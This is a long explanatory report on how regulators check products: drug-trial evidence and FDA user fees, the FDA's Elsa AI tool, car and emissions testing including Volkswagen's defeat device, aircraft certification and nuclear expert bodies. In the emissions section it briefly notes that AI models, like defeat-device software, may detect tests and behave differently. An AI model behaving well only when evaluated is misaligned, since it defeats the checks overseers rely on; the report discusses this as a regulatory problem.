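The value of a second trial depends on how likely the drug was to work before testing. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. If a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time and passes a useless one 2.5 per cent of the time, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones will pass, so one in five successes is false. If each drug must pass a second, independent trial, 81 working drugs and fewer than one useless drug remain. The second trial removes nearly all the false successes, but it also rejects nine working drugs and adds a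 good deal of time.

If half of the 1,000 drugs work, fewer than 3 per cent of the successes are false after a single trial. By the same logic, the FDA's guide says the usual 2.5 per cent threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when scientists poorly understand the disease or the drug. For serious diseases with few treatments, the FDA would sometimes accept a looser threshold.

These calculations assume that the trials are honest and well run. A second trial with different doctors and a different design also protects against flaws in the first, including fraud, and does so more directly than evidence about similar drugs. The FDA's guide partly makes up for the loss of a second trial by asking for thorough follow-up and very little missing data when a single trial lacks strong outside support. Each reanalysis by the agency's statisticians will matter more, because there will be no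 second result to contradict a mistake.

### AI in FDA reviews

The FDA is also changing how its staff analyse data. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, an AI tool for its employees, including scientific reviewers. By December more than 70 per cent of staff were using it, and the FDA had announced AI agents to help with tasks including pre-approval reviews and checks on those reviews. A 2026 version of Elsa can analyse numerical data and draw charts, according to Hogan Lovells.

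Makary and the agency's chief AI officer both left in the past year, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported doubts about who was in charge of the programme. In September the FDA appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI. The agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November (Bilodeau, 2026), so it has an obvious reason to want reviewers to work faster.

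AI could make reanalysis more thorough. A statistician who now tests three assumptions about patients with missing data could test thirty, and could check the program by having it reproduce a result the sponsor has already reported. Using AI to summarize the company's documents is riskier, because a reviewer who reads a summary of the sponsor's report and has no time to open the patient records relies on the sponsor's analysis, much as European assessors did before the pilot.

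## Industry fees, review deadlines and drug safety

Drug companies pay most of what the FDA spends on reviewing their trials. In the 2025 fiscal year, company fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion spent on reviewing prescription drugs, or 77 per cent, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. In 1993, the first year of the fees, they covered 7 per cent.

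Critics of this arrangement worry that an agency that depends on companies' money will be lenient with them, and that reviewers will hurry because the FDA accepted deadlines in exchange for the money. Critics often conflate these two concerns. Evidence for one doesn't establish the other, because a regulator could charge fees without deadlines, or work to deadlines while funded by taxpayers.

### Fees and the review clock

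Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992, when the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications and too few reviewers to clear it. Companies now pay application fees and annual fees for eligible drugs on the market. The FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025) gives the 2025 rates as $4,310,002 for an application with clinical data, half that for one without, and $403,889 a year for each eligible drug. Small companies and makers of drugs for rare diseases often pay no application fee.

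Congress wanted the fees to add to tax funding, so the FDA may spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug reviews. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million of tax money. The minimum rises from its 1997 level with inflation but not with the growing workload, and fees have paid for most of the programme's growth.

In return, the FDA promises to act on 90 per cent of applications by a set date. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, staff have 60 days after an application arrives to decide whether it is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the deadline is ten months after those 60 days end for a standard application and six months for a priority one, which usually means a drug that could greatly improve treatment of a serious condition. A response to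 a standard application received on 1 January would be due about a year later, and a response to a priority one in early September.

The FDA can meet its goal for acting on an application either by approving it or by sending a complete response letter, which turns the application down for now and lists its faults. If the company corrects them and resubmits, a new review period of two or six months begins. According to preliminary figures, the FDA approved 76 per cent of the priority applications filed in 2024, and 68 per cent of the standard ones, in the first round of review. It nearly always meets its deadlines. Among new drugs filed that year, it acted on time on 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of 29 standard ones, with four more still pending.

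No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out. But the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the FDA would have a harder time asking for renewal if it kept missing the deadlines.

### Negotiating the goals

Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a commitment letter setting out the agency's goals for the next five years. By law, the FDA must also consult congressional committees, academics, health professionals and patient and consumer groups. It has to meet the patient and consumer groups at least monthly during the negotiations and publish minutes of its meetings with industry.

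The companies are more closely involved in the drafting than anyone else outside government. FDA (2026) minutes show that ten agency officials and seven industry representatives, including people from Pfizer, Amgen, Vertex and Bayer, went through the wording of the draft letter at a meeting on 26 March. In April, consumer groups received an overview of the proposed agreement and raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to a separate FDA (2026) summary.

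The agreements influence how the FDA spends its time, although the FDA says the negotiations do not cover policy. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade association that calls itself "a lead industry negotiator", also says the programme cannot alter what the law requires of a drug. The first two agreements concentrated on reviews before sale. The third, which began in 2003, was the first to let the FDA spend some of the fees on monitoring drugs already on the market, and later agreements expanded that work. A company waiting for a decision has an obvious reason to pay for faster reviews, but much less reason to pay to look for side effects in drugs it already sells.

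### Whether payment buys leniency

The fee rules give the FDA almost no financial reason to approve a particular drug. A company owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the agency later decides, and the FDA pools the money instead of assigning it to that company's review.

The annual fees give the FDA little financial reason to approve any one drug, even though companies pay them only on approved drugs and they are meant to supply 80 per cent of fee revenue. The law sets the total the FDA should collect, and the agency then divides it among the products for which it expects companies to pay. In 2025 it divided about $1.183 billion among 2,929 products. One more product would have cut each fee by about $138 and left the planned total unchanged. Actual receipts can differ from the plan, but a single extra fee would still be trivial in a programme of this size.

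BIO (2026) therefore has good reason to argue that the fees do not change safety standards or force the FDA to take shortcuts. The FDA's dependence on the industry as a whole is a stronger reason for worry. If the fees lapsed, the FDA would lose about three-quarters of its drug review money, and at the end of the 2025 fiscal year it had reserves for about 11.5 weeks. In 2022 Congress renewed the fees on the last possible day, and the FDA then had to plead with companies to pay quickly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*.

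Companies would also suffer from a lapse, since their applications would wait longer. The agency's dependence on fees could still make its leaders reluctant to adopt a policy that most of the industry opposed. This influence is hard to measure because nearly every new drug since 1992 has gone through the same system. Comparing drugs whose makers paid an application fee with drugs whose makers were exempt would be a poor test, because most exemptions go to drugs for rare diseases, which companies usually have to test on fewer patients.

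### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Researchers have better evidence on deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that since the 1992 Act, FDA approvals had bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

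Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so these estimates were very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also challenged the data, and the authors corrected errors but stood by their main conclusion. The original ratios are therefore at best a rough guide. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and three other researchers, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

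Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) provided a more independent test in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. They followed 222 new drugs, approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years and counted 123 withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety announcements, affecting 71 drugs. Three of these events were withdrawals and 61 were boxed warnings, according to a summary on a BMJ blog.

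The FDA had approved 52 of the drugs within 60 days of their deadlines. After adjusting for other differences, Downing and colleagues found that these drugs had 1.9 times the rate of safety events (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This estimate is smaller and much more precise than the one Carpenter and colleagues first reported. If the deadlines caused all of the difference, they would account for about 21 of the 123 events, by a crude calculation.

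The deadlines may not have caused the later safety problems. Reviewers probably approve drugs with strong evidence early and spend all the available time on those with a worrying side effect or an ambiguous trial. The doubtful drugs would then be approved near the deadline and have more safety problems later, even if nobody rushed. Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events, which fits this explanation, so a short review was not dangerous in itself.

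A better comparison would be with drugs approved shortly after a missed deadline. Those are presumably difficult cases too, but the reviewers took extra time. But the FDA now misses so few deadlines that there are hardly any such drugs to study. According to Fricker's report for ecancer, the 2017 paper also called for more research on how near-deadline approval affects safety.

A safety event does not prove that the FDA made a mistake, either. Some side effects are too rare to appear in a trial and will be found only after the drug is on sale, however long the review takes. Even if the agency had known of the risk, it might have approved the drug with a stronger warning. Approving drugs on less evidence appears to matter at least as much as approving them near a deadline. In the 2017 study, drugs with accelerated approval, which rests on surrogate endpoints, had 2.2 times the rate of safety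 events of other drugs. Of the 52 new cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020, 36 later had some FDA safety action and two left the market over safety, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*.

The deadline studies justify concern about the final weeks of a review, especially about doubtful applications that are still undecided by then. They are weak evidence against short reviews in general and do not test whether fees make the FDA lenient.

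### The benefits of faster approval

Reviews have become much faster since 1992. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) compares an average of more than 29 months in 1992 with current medians of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, and its comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because a few very slow reviews raise an average more than a median. But KFF Health News also reported a large fall in the average, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

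The Chamber adds that 70 per cent of new medicines used to be approved abroad first, while about 70 per cent are now approved first in the United States. Faster reviews probably contributed, but where a medicine is first approved also depends on where companies apply first.

Earlier approval can matter a great deal to seriously ill patients. If a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, approving it 17 months sooner would prevent about 1,400. The public seldom blames drug regulators for deaths caused by delay, just as it seldom blames nuclear regulators for late reactors. This makes regulators more cautious, and deadlines help counter that caution.

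Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that the user fee laws had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by bringing drugs to market sooner. Their extreme upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that were submitted under the first two agreements and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

The estimate of the benefit, though expressed in years of life, was converted from an economic gain of $14 billion to $31 billion. That gain includes $7 billion to $11 billion for the drug companies, and without their share the lower estimate would be about half as large. The estimate of the harm leaves out drugs that injured people but stayed on sale. Still, on these figures the gain to patients looks larger than the harm, so the better response to the deadline studies is probably to give reviewers more time on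 doubtful cases rather than slow down every review.

### Fees at the NRC and taxes at the FAA

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on its industry's money even more than FDA drug reviewers do. A law passed in 2019 requires it to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. It charges applicants by the hour for reviews and operating plants an annual fee.

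Hourly billing gives applicants a reason to complain about every additional question, because they pay for the time NRC staff spend on it. It also invites suspicion that the agency is padding the bill. The FDA's flat fee avoids both problems, since a difficult review costs the company no more in fees than an easy one. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress cut the hourly rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

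The NRC can keep collecting fees without negotiating new goals with the industry every five years, but it still has deadlines, including the 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors that President Trump ordered in 2025.

The FAA does not charge American manufacturers for certifying aircraft designs in the United States. It gets most of its money from taxes on airline tickets and fuel and from general taxation. Yet government auditors found that the FAA engineers overseeing Boeing also worked under pressure to meet certification schedules. Abolishing the FDA's fees would therefore probably not remove the pressure on its reviewers, because politicians and companies can still demand quick decisions from a tax-funded agency.

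Tax funding did not give the FAA enough staff to do its own checking, so the agency delegated much of the work to Boeing's employees. The FDA's fees pay for government reviewers who do not answer to the companies whose drugs they review. This leaves individual reviewers more independent than under the FAA's arrangement, even though more of the FDA's money comes from industry.

### The 2027 renewal and very fast reviews

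The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA published the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. In November, a senior FDA official said the midterm election results were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

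The proposal would generally keep the existing review times, with one exception. If inspectors find faults at a drug's factory, the FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months, while the company responds, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). At present, reviewers may have to turn down an otherwise good drug because time has run out. A similar extension could help reviewers who have unresolved doubts about a drug's safety, and the deadline studies suggest they need it more.

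The FDA would also hire an outside body to examine its first-round decisions, mainly to reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions. These are mostly the industry's complaints. Because the assessment would cover the timing of approvals, the assessors could also check whether drugs approved closest to their deadlines had more safety problems later, but this is not one of the assessment's stated aims.

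Two separate changes to the fees would need an act of Congress. One would halve the application fee if a company's data included an early-stage trial based in the United States and begun after 1 October 2027. The other would limit the small-business waiver to American companies. Neither would change the evidence the FDA requires, but both would use the fees to promote domestic industry, which has little to do with paying for reviews.

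The FDA has tried to make some reviews much faster than the agreement requires. The current agreement created a pilot, Split Real-Time Application Review, that speeds up decisions on new uses of approved drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments. In June 2025 the agency announced a much faster program, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, under which it aimed to decide on selected drugs within one to two months of the final submission. Companies would submit parts of the application early, and the FDA could take longer if the trial results were ambiguous or the review was complex.

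Downing and colleagues' result on short reviews offers only limited reassurance about this programme. The drugs in their study that were reviewed in under 200 days seem to have moved quickly partly because reviewers found little to worry about. With a voucher, the FDA promises a quick decision before reviewers have seen the whole application, so the programme could include drugs that would otherwise have needed most of a year of review. The main protection is the FDA's freedom to extend the review, which will work only if reviewers feel able to use it on a drug the commissioner has personally chosen.

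The FDA said it would give vouchers to companies that served national priorities, including moving drug manufacturing to the United States. A company could therefore earn a faster review through its investment plans, even though those plans are not evidence of whether its drug is safe.

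## Government test facilities for vehicles and aircraft

The FDA judges drug trials without running them, but three other American agencies can test a company's product themselves. NHTSA, the car safety agency, pays private laboratories to crash cars and has a research centre in Ohio. The EPA measures exhaust at its own laboratory in Michigan, and the FAA employs test pilots and runs a technical centre in New Jersey.

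These agencies test for compliance, for research and for consumer ratings. Compliance tests check whether a product meets a legal minimum, and a failure can lead to a recall or a refused certificate. Research tests help agencies write standards, investigate suspected defects and learn how to test new technology. Ratings compare products that are already legal, so a poor rating costs a manufacturer sales but does not force it to change the product. One contract to buy and lease test vehicles for NHTSA covers the offices responsible for all three kinds of testing.

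### How NHTSA tests cars

Carmakers have certified their own vehicles since the 1966 Act, so NHTSA runs its compliance tests on products already on sale. Each year, its compliance office chooses vehicles to test and invites dealers to bid to supply them. It takes smaller items at random from shops, warehouses and factories, according to NHTSA.

Contractors do all of NHTSA's compliance testing. The agency's *FMVSS 208, 212, 219, 301, 305 Compliance Testing Contract*, which covers a group of crash standards, is worth an estimated $700,000 to $2 million, and the government supplies the cars. NHTSA writes a step-by-step procedure for each standard so that different laboratories test in the same way. Manufacturers can read these procedures, and NHTSA advises them to test more severely than the procedures require. It also warns that a product that passes may still violate the standard, because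 a procedure can leave out some of the standard's requirements.

Publishing the procedure is fair to companies that have to certify their cars in advance, but it also lets them design for the test. In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private body that rates cars, tested seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in crashes of the driver's front corner into a barrier. When it crashed the passenger's front corner instead, only one of the seven did as well. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side they expected the institute to hit.

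If a car fails a compliance test, the manufacturer usually recalls it without a formal order. If the company refuses, NHTSA can hold a public hearing and then order it to notify owners and fix the fault free of charge.

Compliance tests have led to recalls of more than 3.5 million vehicles and pieces of equipment since 2022, according to NHTSA's *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025). That is a small share of all recalls, which covered more than 35 million in 2024 alone. A car can meet every federal standard and still have a leaking fuel line, so NHTSA finds many faults through other evidence, including about 80,000 consumer complaints a year. In the same document, NHTSA credits enforcement of the standards with preventing "tens of thousands of fatalities every year", but much of that effect probably comes from the standards themselves, since most carmakers would presumably still fit seat belts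 and airbags if NHTSA tested fewer cars.

NHTSA does its own applied research at the Vehicle Research and Test Center in East Liberty, Ohio. Engineers there examine suspected defects, as they did in 2010 after reports of Toyotas accelerating unexpectedly. The agency's researchers also develop crash dummies and test procedures, and are working out how to assess automated driving on test tracks and in simulation. Without a workable test, NHTSA would struggle to write or enforce an objective standard for a new technology.

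### The EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor

Before the EPA certifies a group of similar vehicles, the manufacturer measures the exhaust of cars that have covered 2,000 to 6,000 miles and sends in the results. EPA staff then decide whether to repeat the test at the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory in Ann Arbor. They repeat 10 to 15 per cent of manufacturers' vehicle tests, according to EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*.

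For the basic test, technicians leave the car with its engine off for 12 to 36 hours. They then run it through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers (a dynamometer) at 68 to 86°F, collecting the exhaust from the moment the cold engine starts. Other tests cover fast driving, air conditioning at 95°F and a cold start at 20°F. Because the conditions are always the same, the EPA can compare its result directly with the manufacturer's. A large difference suggests that one laboratory has made a mistake or that the manufacturer's figures are unreliable.

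The laboratory also tests used cars, usually one to seven years old, according to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*. Emission controls must last up to 150,000 miles, and testing a nearly new car can't show whether they will. Manufacturers predict the wear by driving a car that far or by ageing its parts quickly on a bench, and they must later test cars in use and report the results. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017), a study partly funded by the EPA, concludes from a 1978 Chrysler recall that engines in use can perform very differently from their prototypes.

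### How far random tests deter cheating

A regulator that tests only a sample of models hopes the risk of selection will keep every manufacturer honest. If it retests a random 15 per cent of models each year, a given model has about a 48 per cent chance of being selected at least once in four years (1 − 0.85^4).

TransportPolicy.net's *US* reports that the EPA has checked about 15 per cent of vehicle groups a year in recent years, but it chose a third of those deliberately rather than at random. A group that aroused no suspicion therefore had about a 10 per cent chance of being checked each year, or 34 per cent over four years.

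Whether these odds deter cheating depends on the penalty and on how well the test detects it. Suppose a company saves $300 a car by cheating and has a 48 per cent chance of selection. If the test always exposed the cheating, a fine of about $630 a car would cancel the expected gain. If each test had a one in ten chance of exposing it, the company's chance of being caught over four years would fall to about 6 per cent, and the fine would have to be about $5,100. The maximum under the Clean Air Act was $45,268 a vehicle in 2017, according to He and Jin, which is well above both fines.

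But if a car's software can detect the test and meet the standard until it ends, the chance of catching the violation is zero and no fine is large enough to deter the manufacturer. Testing every car model every year or buying the cars from dealers would not help, since every car sold would carry the same software. The regulator has to run a test that the software does not detect, and the same problem now arises with AI models.

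### Volkswagen's diesel cars

University researchers who were not looking for fraud uncovered the best-known case of a product detecting a test. By 2012, European researchers had found that diesel cars gave off more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, decided to test cars sold in the United States to show European legislators that diesels could be cleaner, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers it hired.

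The team at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on set routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. Two of the cars also went through the standard tests at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator.

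The two Volkswagens met the emissions standard in the laboratory but not on the road. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The team found the gap by comparing the same cars in the official test and outside it, which the EPA's routine checks did not do. The gap did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because a faulty part or a badly tuned engine could also have explained it.

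CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. Michael Horn, who ran its American business, told Congress that in the spring of 2014 he learned of a possible violation that the company could fix. He also learned that regulators could test for a "defeat device", which weakens emission controls outside the test (Horn, 2015). In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall to update the software. CARB then tested repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high.

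The regulators refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results, and on 3 September 2015 it admitted using a defeat device. This was software that detected from the steering, speed and other signals when the car was being tested, and turned on the full emission controls only then. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September, according to the House Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee's *Majority Memorandum for October 8, 2015, Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee Hearing* (2015). Fortune (2015) reported that Volkswagen had put such software in 11 million cars worldwide, about half a million of them sold in the United States.

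The researchers found the discrepancy, but the company told the truth about it only because regulators could refuse to approve its cars for the next year. NHTSA has no power to withhold approval, because manufacturers certify their own cars. It would have had to prove a violation while the company kept selling them.

### Why the EPA missed it

At a House hearing that October, lawmakers asked why university researchers had discovered the fraud before the EPA did, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI). The EPA tested only a few dozen used vehicles a year, and neither those tests nor the ones manufacturers ran on customers' cars had detected the fraud, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). The cars would have passed additional tests of the same kind.

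The EPA had reason to know this, because in the 1990s it had caught General Motors and several makers of heavy diesel engines using defeat devices. He and Jin attribute both discoveries to the agency's research-oriented tests, and conclude from the General Motors case that regulators need to test under a wide range of driving conditions. An agency that cuts research to protect its compliance tests may therefore lose its best chance of catching a manufacturer that has studied those tests.

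A week after the notice of violation, the head of the EPA's compliance division wrote to manufacturers that they should expect extra tests for defeat devices (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). These tests could use any driving pattern and conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use. Daly and Krisher (2015) described this as adding on-road testing. The letter cited a regulation already in force, so the EPA could have run such tests earlier without a new law.

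CARB also said it would look for similar devices in other manufacturers' cars. In January 2017 this wider search led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose software, found through the new tests, that raised emissions from about 104,000 diesel vehicles. By then Volkswagen had agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 per car, in a partial settlement with the American authorities and car owners. The prospect of such a large penalty had not deterred Volkswagen, presumably because the people responsible thought they were unlikely to be caught.

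Unpredictable tests have drawbacks. Traffic, hills and weather change the result of a road test, so a regulator can't treat every high reading as a violation. It is also unfair to fail a company on a condition that isn't in the rules. The EPA sensibly uses the standard tests to decide whether a car passes and the unpredictable ones to find cars whose results need explaining.

### Europe's private technical services

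In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval from only one country's authority to sell a model in every member country. Technical services, mostly private companies such as Germany's TÜV firms, do much of the testing. The authority decides which companies may test, but the carmaker chooses one of them and pays it. The carmaker can also choose which country to apply in. A strict technical service or authority may therefore lose business to a more lenient one.

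The Volkswagen case, often cited as evidence against having manufacturers pay testers, is weaker evidence than it looks. Volkswagen's software fooled both the European testers, whom manufacturers paid, and the EPA, which had its own laboratory and did not depend on manufacturers for business. The EPA's independence did not help while both were running a test that the car could detect.

Europe's more serious weakness was its oversight after approval. Authorities did little testing of cars already on sale, and the country that had approved a model was mainly responsible for acting against it. That country might also be the manufacturer's home and have jobs at stake.

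The EU had begun to change the test before the scandal. A European Commission working group was already preparing to add road tests to car approvals, according to ICCT (2014). Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a road test with portable equipment like that used in West Virginia.

A broader reform took effect in September 2020. National authorities must now test vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. A country that registered two million must test at least 50. The European Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 a vehicle. Authorities have to check the technical services more closely, but manufacturers still choose and pay these services, which gives them an incentive to be lenient. The reform relies on later government tests to catch vehicles that the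 services should have failed.

### What the FAA tests itself

The FAA's test pilots and flight test engineers use the manufacturer's aircraft. Once the FAA is satisfied with the results of the manufacturer's own flights, it authorises official test flights, in which its staff repeat some of the manoeuvres and judge how the aircraft handles. Pilots can detect awkward handling that the manufacturer might play down in a written report. But they can only try a limited number of situations, and they may not know which ones matter, as with the 737 MAX.

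The FAA leaves most ground testing to the manufacturers, which own the necessary rigs. Manufacturers bend wings until they break, run hydraulic and electrical systems on full-size frames, and destroy engines to see whether the casing contains a broken blade. An airliner's structure must hold for at least three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In September 2019, FAA staff were watching Boeing bend the wings of a 777X for this test when the fuselage split open at about 99 per cent of the required load.

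Government staff can learn a lot by watching a structural test of an aircraft, because a company can hardly hide a torn fuselage and a wing responds to the same loads in the same way on a test rig as in flight. Watching is much less useful with software, because an observer may see a system respond correctly to every case the company has chosen and still know little about how it responds to others.

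The FAA's William J. Hughes Technical Center, near Atlantic City, New Jersey, works mainly on research and air traffic control systems. Unlike the Ann Arbor laboratory, it doesn't repeat manufacturers' certification tests. Its researchers have burned aircraft cabins to learn how fire spreads, and their results led the FAA to require fire-resistant seat cushions.

Such research can also stop a regulator from adopting a bad rule. In the early 1980s, the FAA was considering a fuel additive meant to prevent fireballs in crashes, which had looked promising in smaller tests. In December 1984, the FAA and NASA crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 carrying the treated fuel in the California desert. The plane caught fire anyway, and the FAA dropped the idea. A single manufacturer would have had little reason to pay for that experiment.

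### Budgets and staff in 2025–26

Funding and staff at the two vehicle agencies have fallen since 2025. The table gives figures by fiscal year from NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* and EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026), with staff counted as full-time equivalents.

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
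|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA enforcement | $19.3 million | $15.7 million | No separate figure |
| NHTSA staff, whole agency | 782 | 590 | 544 |
| EPA vehicle and fuel programme | $111.6 million | $109.8 million | $104.0 million |
| EPA staff in that programme | 325 | 266 | 304 |

NHTSA's enforcement budget pays for checking compliance with standards, as well as for defect investigations and work on odometer fraud. The compliance portion was $14.8 million in 2024 and $12.5 million in 2025. For 2026, the administration requested only $8.5 million for compliance but sought more for defects. NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff between 2025 and 2026. The further staff reduction proposed for 2027 would come from moving support staff to another part of the Transportation Department, so it is less serious than it looks.

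The EPA's figures cover rule-writing and renewable fuels as well as the Ann Arbor laboratory. The EPA plans to keep repeating manufacturers' tests before certification and expects about 4,900 requests for certificates in 2027, well above the number it issued in 2007 and 2008. It wants to rebuild some of the lost staff, partly to carry out mandatory testing and speed up reviews. In fiscal year 2027 it will be in the fifth year of a 24-year contract to replace the laboratory's worn-out heating, cooling and ventilation equipment, which the laboratory needs to keep test temperatures steady.

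Lost expertise may be a bigger problem for the laboratory than money. Tricia Paff, a union official there, told a local radio station that several national experts had left because of federal cuts, and that for some tasks only "one or two people across the nation" knew how to do the work. The station's report, *AFGE union workers at Ann Arbor's EPA lab face continuing challenges* (Longoria, 2025), says the departures reduced what the laboratory could do. The union was campaigning against the cuts, but its claim is plausible given the fall in staff. In April 2026, EPA described the laboratory as state of the art and listed certification, tests of engines in use and fuel analysis among its services (EPA, 2026).

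The FAA's research and development budget was steadier, at $568 million in 2024 and about $560 million in 2025, but the president proposed cutting it to $468 million for 2026, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for Transportation (400) R&D and R&D plant*. In the same budget, he proposed cutting NASA's aeronautics research from $764 million to $416 million. These sums cover far more than the New Jersey centre, but not the ordinary work of certifying aircraft. A cut would therefore do little to delay the next airliner's approval, but it could leave the FAA with fewer independent results to use when it writes standards for later airliners.

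## Laboratories and expert bodies behind nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have to use calculations and experiments on scale models to judge how a reactor would behave in an accident, and they may not have their own specialists for either. Many therefore depend on a technical support organisation, a body of scientists and engineers that supplies them with analysis and research.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes international standards for nuclear safety. According to its 2018 publication *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions*, a support organisation maintains its expertise over the long term, whereas an ordinary contractor can break up its team after finishing a job. The regulator makes the decisions and stays responsible for them even when it follows the experts' advice.

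The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has no laboratory. It mostly examines other people's calculations, and it publishes letters criticising the work of both the applicant and the NRC's staff.

A regulator's decision-makers can also overrule its technical experts. In 2019, NRC staff reviewing a small reactor from the American company NuScale Power wanted to assume that a new type of valve might fail to close. NuScale disagreed, so the staff asked the five commissioners, who told them not to assume that failure, according to the NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses*. NuScale removed the valve from part of the emergency cooling system in its next design, according to the *Safety Evaluation Report by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

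### Inside or outside the regulator

The United States keeps its experts inside the regulator. The NRC's research office develops the agency's computer codes, runs calculations for the licensing staff and hires the Energy Department's national laboratories for work it cannot do itself. The IAEA points out that in-house experts are available without a tender and already know how the regulator works. But they have no competitors, so they must take more care to stay up to date.

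Other countries use a separate expert body, but its independence from the regulator varies. Germany's federal government and the TÜV inspection companies own most of GRS, a non-profit company that advises the government on reactor safety. Belgium's regulator controls Bel V, a foundation whose staff also inspect plants. Until the end of 2024, France had the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), which was independent of the regulator and also advised the health and labour ministries.

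A separate body can choose some of its own research and may notice a problem that the regulator has not asked about. The IAEA recommends this kind of independence, but maintaining expertise through research, training and equipment can take as much of a support organisation's effort as advising the regulator.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan moved its experts into the regulator. In March 2014 the new Nuclear Regulation Authority absorbed its separate support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization. The Authority still commissions some research from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which runs reactors that the Authority regulates.

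### Checking the NuScale reactor

NuScale applied at the end of 2016 for approval of a reactor that circulates water through its core by natural convection, without pumps. A steel containment vessel fits closely around the reactor and sits in a pool. In an accident, valves open, steam from the core condenses on the cold wall of the containment vessel, and the water runs back to the core.

NuScale used its own computer code, NRELAP5, to calculate how its reactor would behave in accidents, and tested the code against experiments on a scale model at Oregon State University. The model is a third of the reactor's length but only 1/253 of its volume, according to *Analysis of Blowdown Event in Small Modular Natural Circulation Integral Test Facility*. This makes it proportionally much thinner, with about 1/84 of the reactor's cross-section and more wall for each litre of water, so engineers cannot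 simply scale up its readings. They use the experiments to check the code, and then use the code to predict what the full-size reactor would do.

NRC staff modelled NuScale's reactor in the agency's own code, TRACE, to check the company's conclusion that the core would survive certain accidents in which the control rods failed to insert (Yarsky, 2021). A second code can expose mistakes in the first, but TRACE and NuScale's code, NRELAP5, both descend partly from RELAP5, an older code from the Energy Department's Idaho laboratory, so they may share some errors.

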